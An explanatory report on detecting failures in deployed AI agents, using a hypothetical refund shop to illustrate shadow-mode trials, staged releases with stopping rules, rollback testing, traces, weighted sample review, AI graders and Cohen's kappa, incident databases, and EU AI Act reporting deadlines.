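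Some experimental evidence suggests that shadow mode finds faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, such as those that control robots. Tests in an isolated environment found 60% of the detected regressions (things the new version did worse), and the other 40% appeared only in shadow mode. Unstable retries, for instance, appeared only under live timing. These percentages cover only detected regressions, so the number that both methods missed is unknown.

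Hospitals use the same method. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, software assessed chest X-rays while radiologists worked without seeing its results. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that such a trial can measure, among other things, the software's accuracy on new cases and its response time. Such a trial can't directly show whether the software saves doctors time, because they aren't using it. The shop would also learn nothing about how employees treat the new version's suggestions or how customers answer its questions.

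*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials in medicine vary widely and lack formal guidance. For business agents, *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan. It predicts that a trial will reveal missing data, false escalations and corrections that employees have been making without telling anyone. The advice is plausible, but it is not evidence of a measured effect.

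### Staged release and rollback

A staged release, by definition, limits how many requests a faulty version can affect. If only 5% of requests reach that version, the other 95% are safe from it. Whether the release also reveals the fault depends on how many cases people check and when they decide to stop.

The shop should set its stopping rule in advance, because a team that has worked on a version for months may explain away the version's first mistakes. Suppose the old version gets 5% of decisions wrong. At 20 requests a day, the first release takes ten days to reach 200 cases, and checking them takes ten hours. A rule that stops the release at the 17th wrong decision would stop a new version with the same 5% error rate about 2.4% of the time, and one with a 10% error rate about 79% of the time. The employee can apply the rule after every case without causing extra false alarms, because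 the number of errors can only rise.

Two hundred cases are too few to rule out rare, severe errors. If none of them contains a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or six a day once the version handles all 400 daily requests. The shop therefore still needs fixed limits in its payment code. Some faults also appear only under unusual conditions, as in Microsoft's November outage.

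A company can also expand an agent's authority in stages. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that first records how employees handle cases, then suggests actions for them to accept or reject, then automates some steps and leaves uncertain ones to people. The employees' responses become training data, so if automation bias leads them to accept wrong suggestions, the model can learn those mistakes.

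The shop should test its rollback before it needs one. Nubank versions its instructions, procedures and tool descriptions separately, so a team can restore one without undoing the others. Unfinished cases need a separate test, because a refund that the new version has sent for approval might contain fields that the old version can't read. During the first release, the shop could switch back to the old version for an hour and check that every open case still reaches a decision.

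### Traces, metrics and sampled review

Traces help with the problem van der Maden's interviewees described. If the shop refunds the wrong amount, the trace can show whether the database returned the wrong order, the prompt contained an old policy, or the model misread the correct policy. The trace should also record which versions of the model, prompt and tools were used. Gupta and colleagues report that Nubank logs the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call. It masks sensitive fields, restricts access to the logs and limits how long it keeps them.

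Metrics summarize many traces. The shop might watch the average refund, the share of requests refused, the share handed to employees, and the cost per case. For example, it could investigate if a week's average refund is more than 15% above the average for the previous eight weeks. This limit needs adjusting to the shop's normal variation, for the same reasons that the drift tests and alarms do.

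The shop can review a sample to find out whether the decisions behind the metrics were right. In two cases that Pan and colleagues describe, a model scores its confidence in each answer, and experts check the low-scoring answers and a random share of the high-scoring ones. This directs attention to risky cases, but the shop has to weight the results to estimate its overall error rate. Suppose employees check all 40 low-scoring decisions from one day and find 8 errors, then check 36 of the other 360 and find 1. That one error represents about 10 among the 360, so the estimate is 18 errors in 400 decisions, or 4.5%. Dividing the 9 errors by the 76 checked decisions, without weighting, would give 12%.

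### AI models as graders

An AI grader is a model that scores another model's output against written criteria. It can process thousands of replies and assess qualities that are hard to express in code, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question. Nubank used one to determine whether its agent had transferred a customer to a person unnecessarily. In Pan and colleagues' study, every interviewed team that used AI graders combined them with human review.

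Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4, used as a grader, agreed with human preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4 is an old model, and agreeing with people's preferences doesn't mean a grader can spot a wrong refund. Kaynar and colleagues' first grader could barely tell fabricated answers from correct ones.

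Simple agreement is also misleading when errors are rare. If 5% of refunds are wrong, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 95% of the time. A grader that catches half of the wrong refunds and rejects an equal number of good ones also agrees 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0 for the first grader and about 0.47 for the second. Gupta and colleagues require sufficient agreement between people before trusting an automated grader, and give a kappa above 0.8 as an example of high agreement.

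Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that AI graders can favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and text from their own model, and that small changes in the wording of the criteria can change their scores. In the comparison of simulated and real customers, a small OpenAI model graded agents that also ran on OpenAI models, so the grader may share the agents' blind spots.

Using a grader from another company may reduce those blind spots, but, as with voting, it doesn't help if both models read the same outdated policy. The shop should give the grader the order record and the current policy, not the agent's summary of them. Employees should also recheck a random sample of the decisions the grader approved.

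### Incident reviews and databases

An incident review should establish when the first wrong case occurred, when the first warning appeared, when a person noticed, and when the damage stopped. Comparing these times shows whether faster detection or faster repair would have helped more. The review should also add the case to the saved tests and name someone to make each change. The best evidence for this is Wu's own judgment that the checks he added after failures would block most repeats.

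Public databases let companies learn from failures elsewhere. Rao and colleagues list three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria, so their totals aren't comparable. Workshop participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore reflect more failures, wider use of AI or more news coverage.

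The databases probably also miss small harms spread over many people. If an agent wrongly refused $10 to each of 5,000 customers, few would contact a journalist. The shop can still use the recorded cases as ideas for tests, such as checking whether its own agent could delete a live database.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires some monitoring of high-risk systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The company using the system must also monitor it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents.

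Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to a national authority. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

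These duties depend on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately been required to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

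The refund shop's workflow would probably not count as high-risk, but a bank's loan model would. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is no evidence on whether they reduce failures. The reporting deadlines start only when the provider learns of an incident, so they don't by themselves help anyone detect a silent failure.
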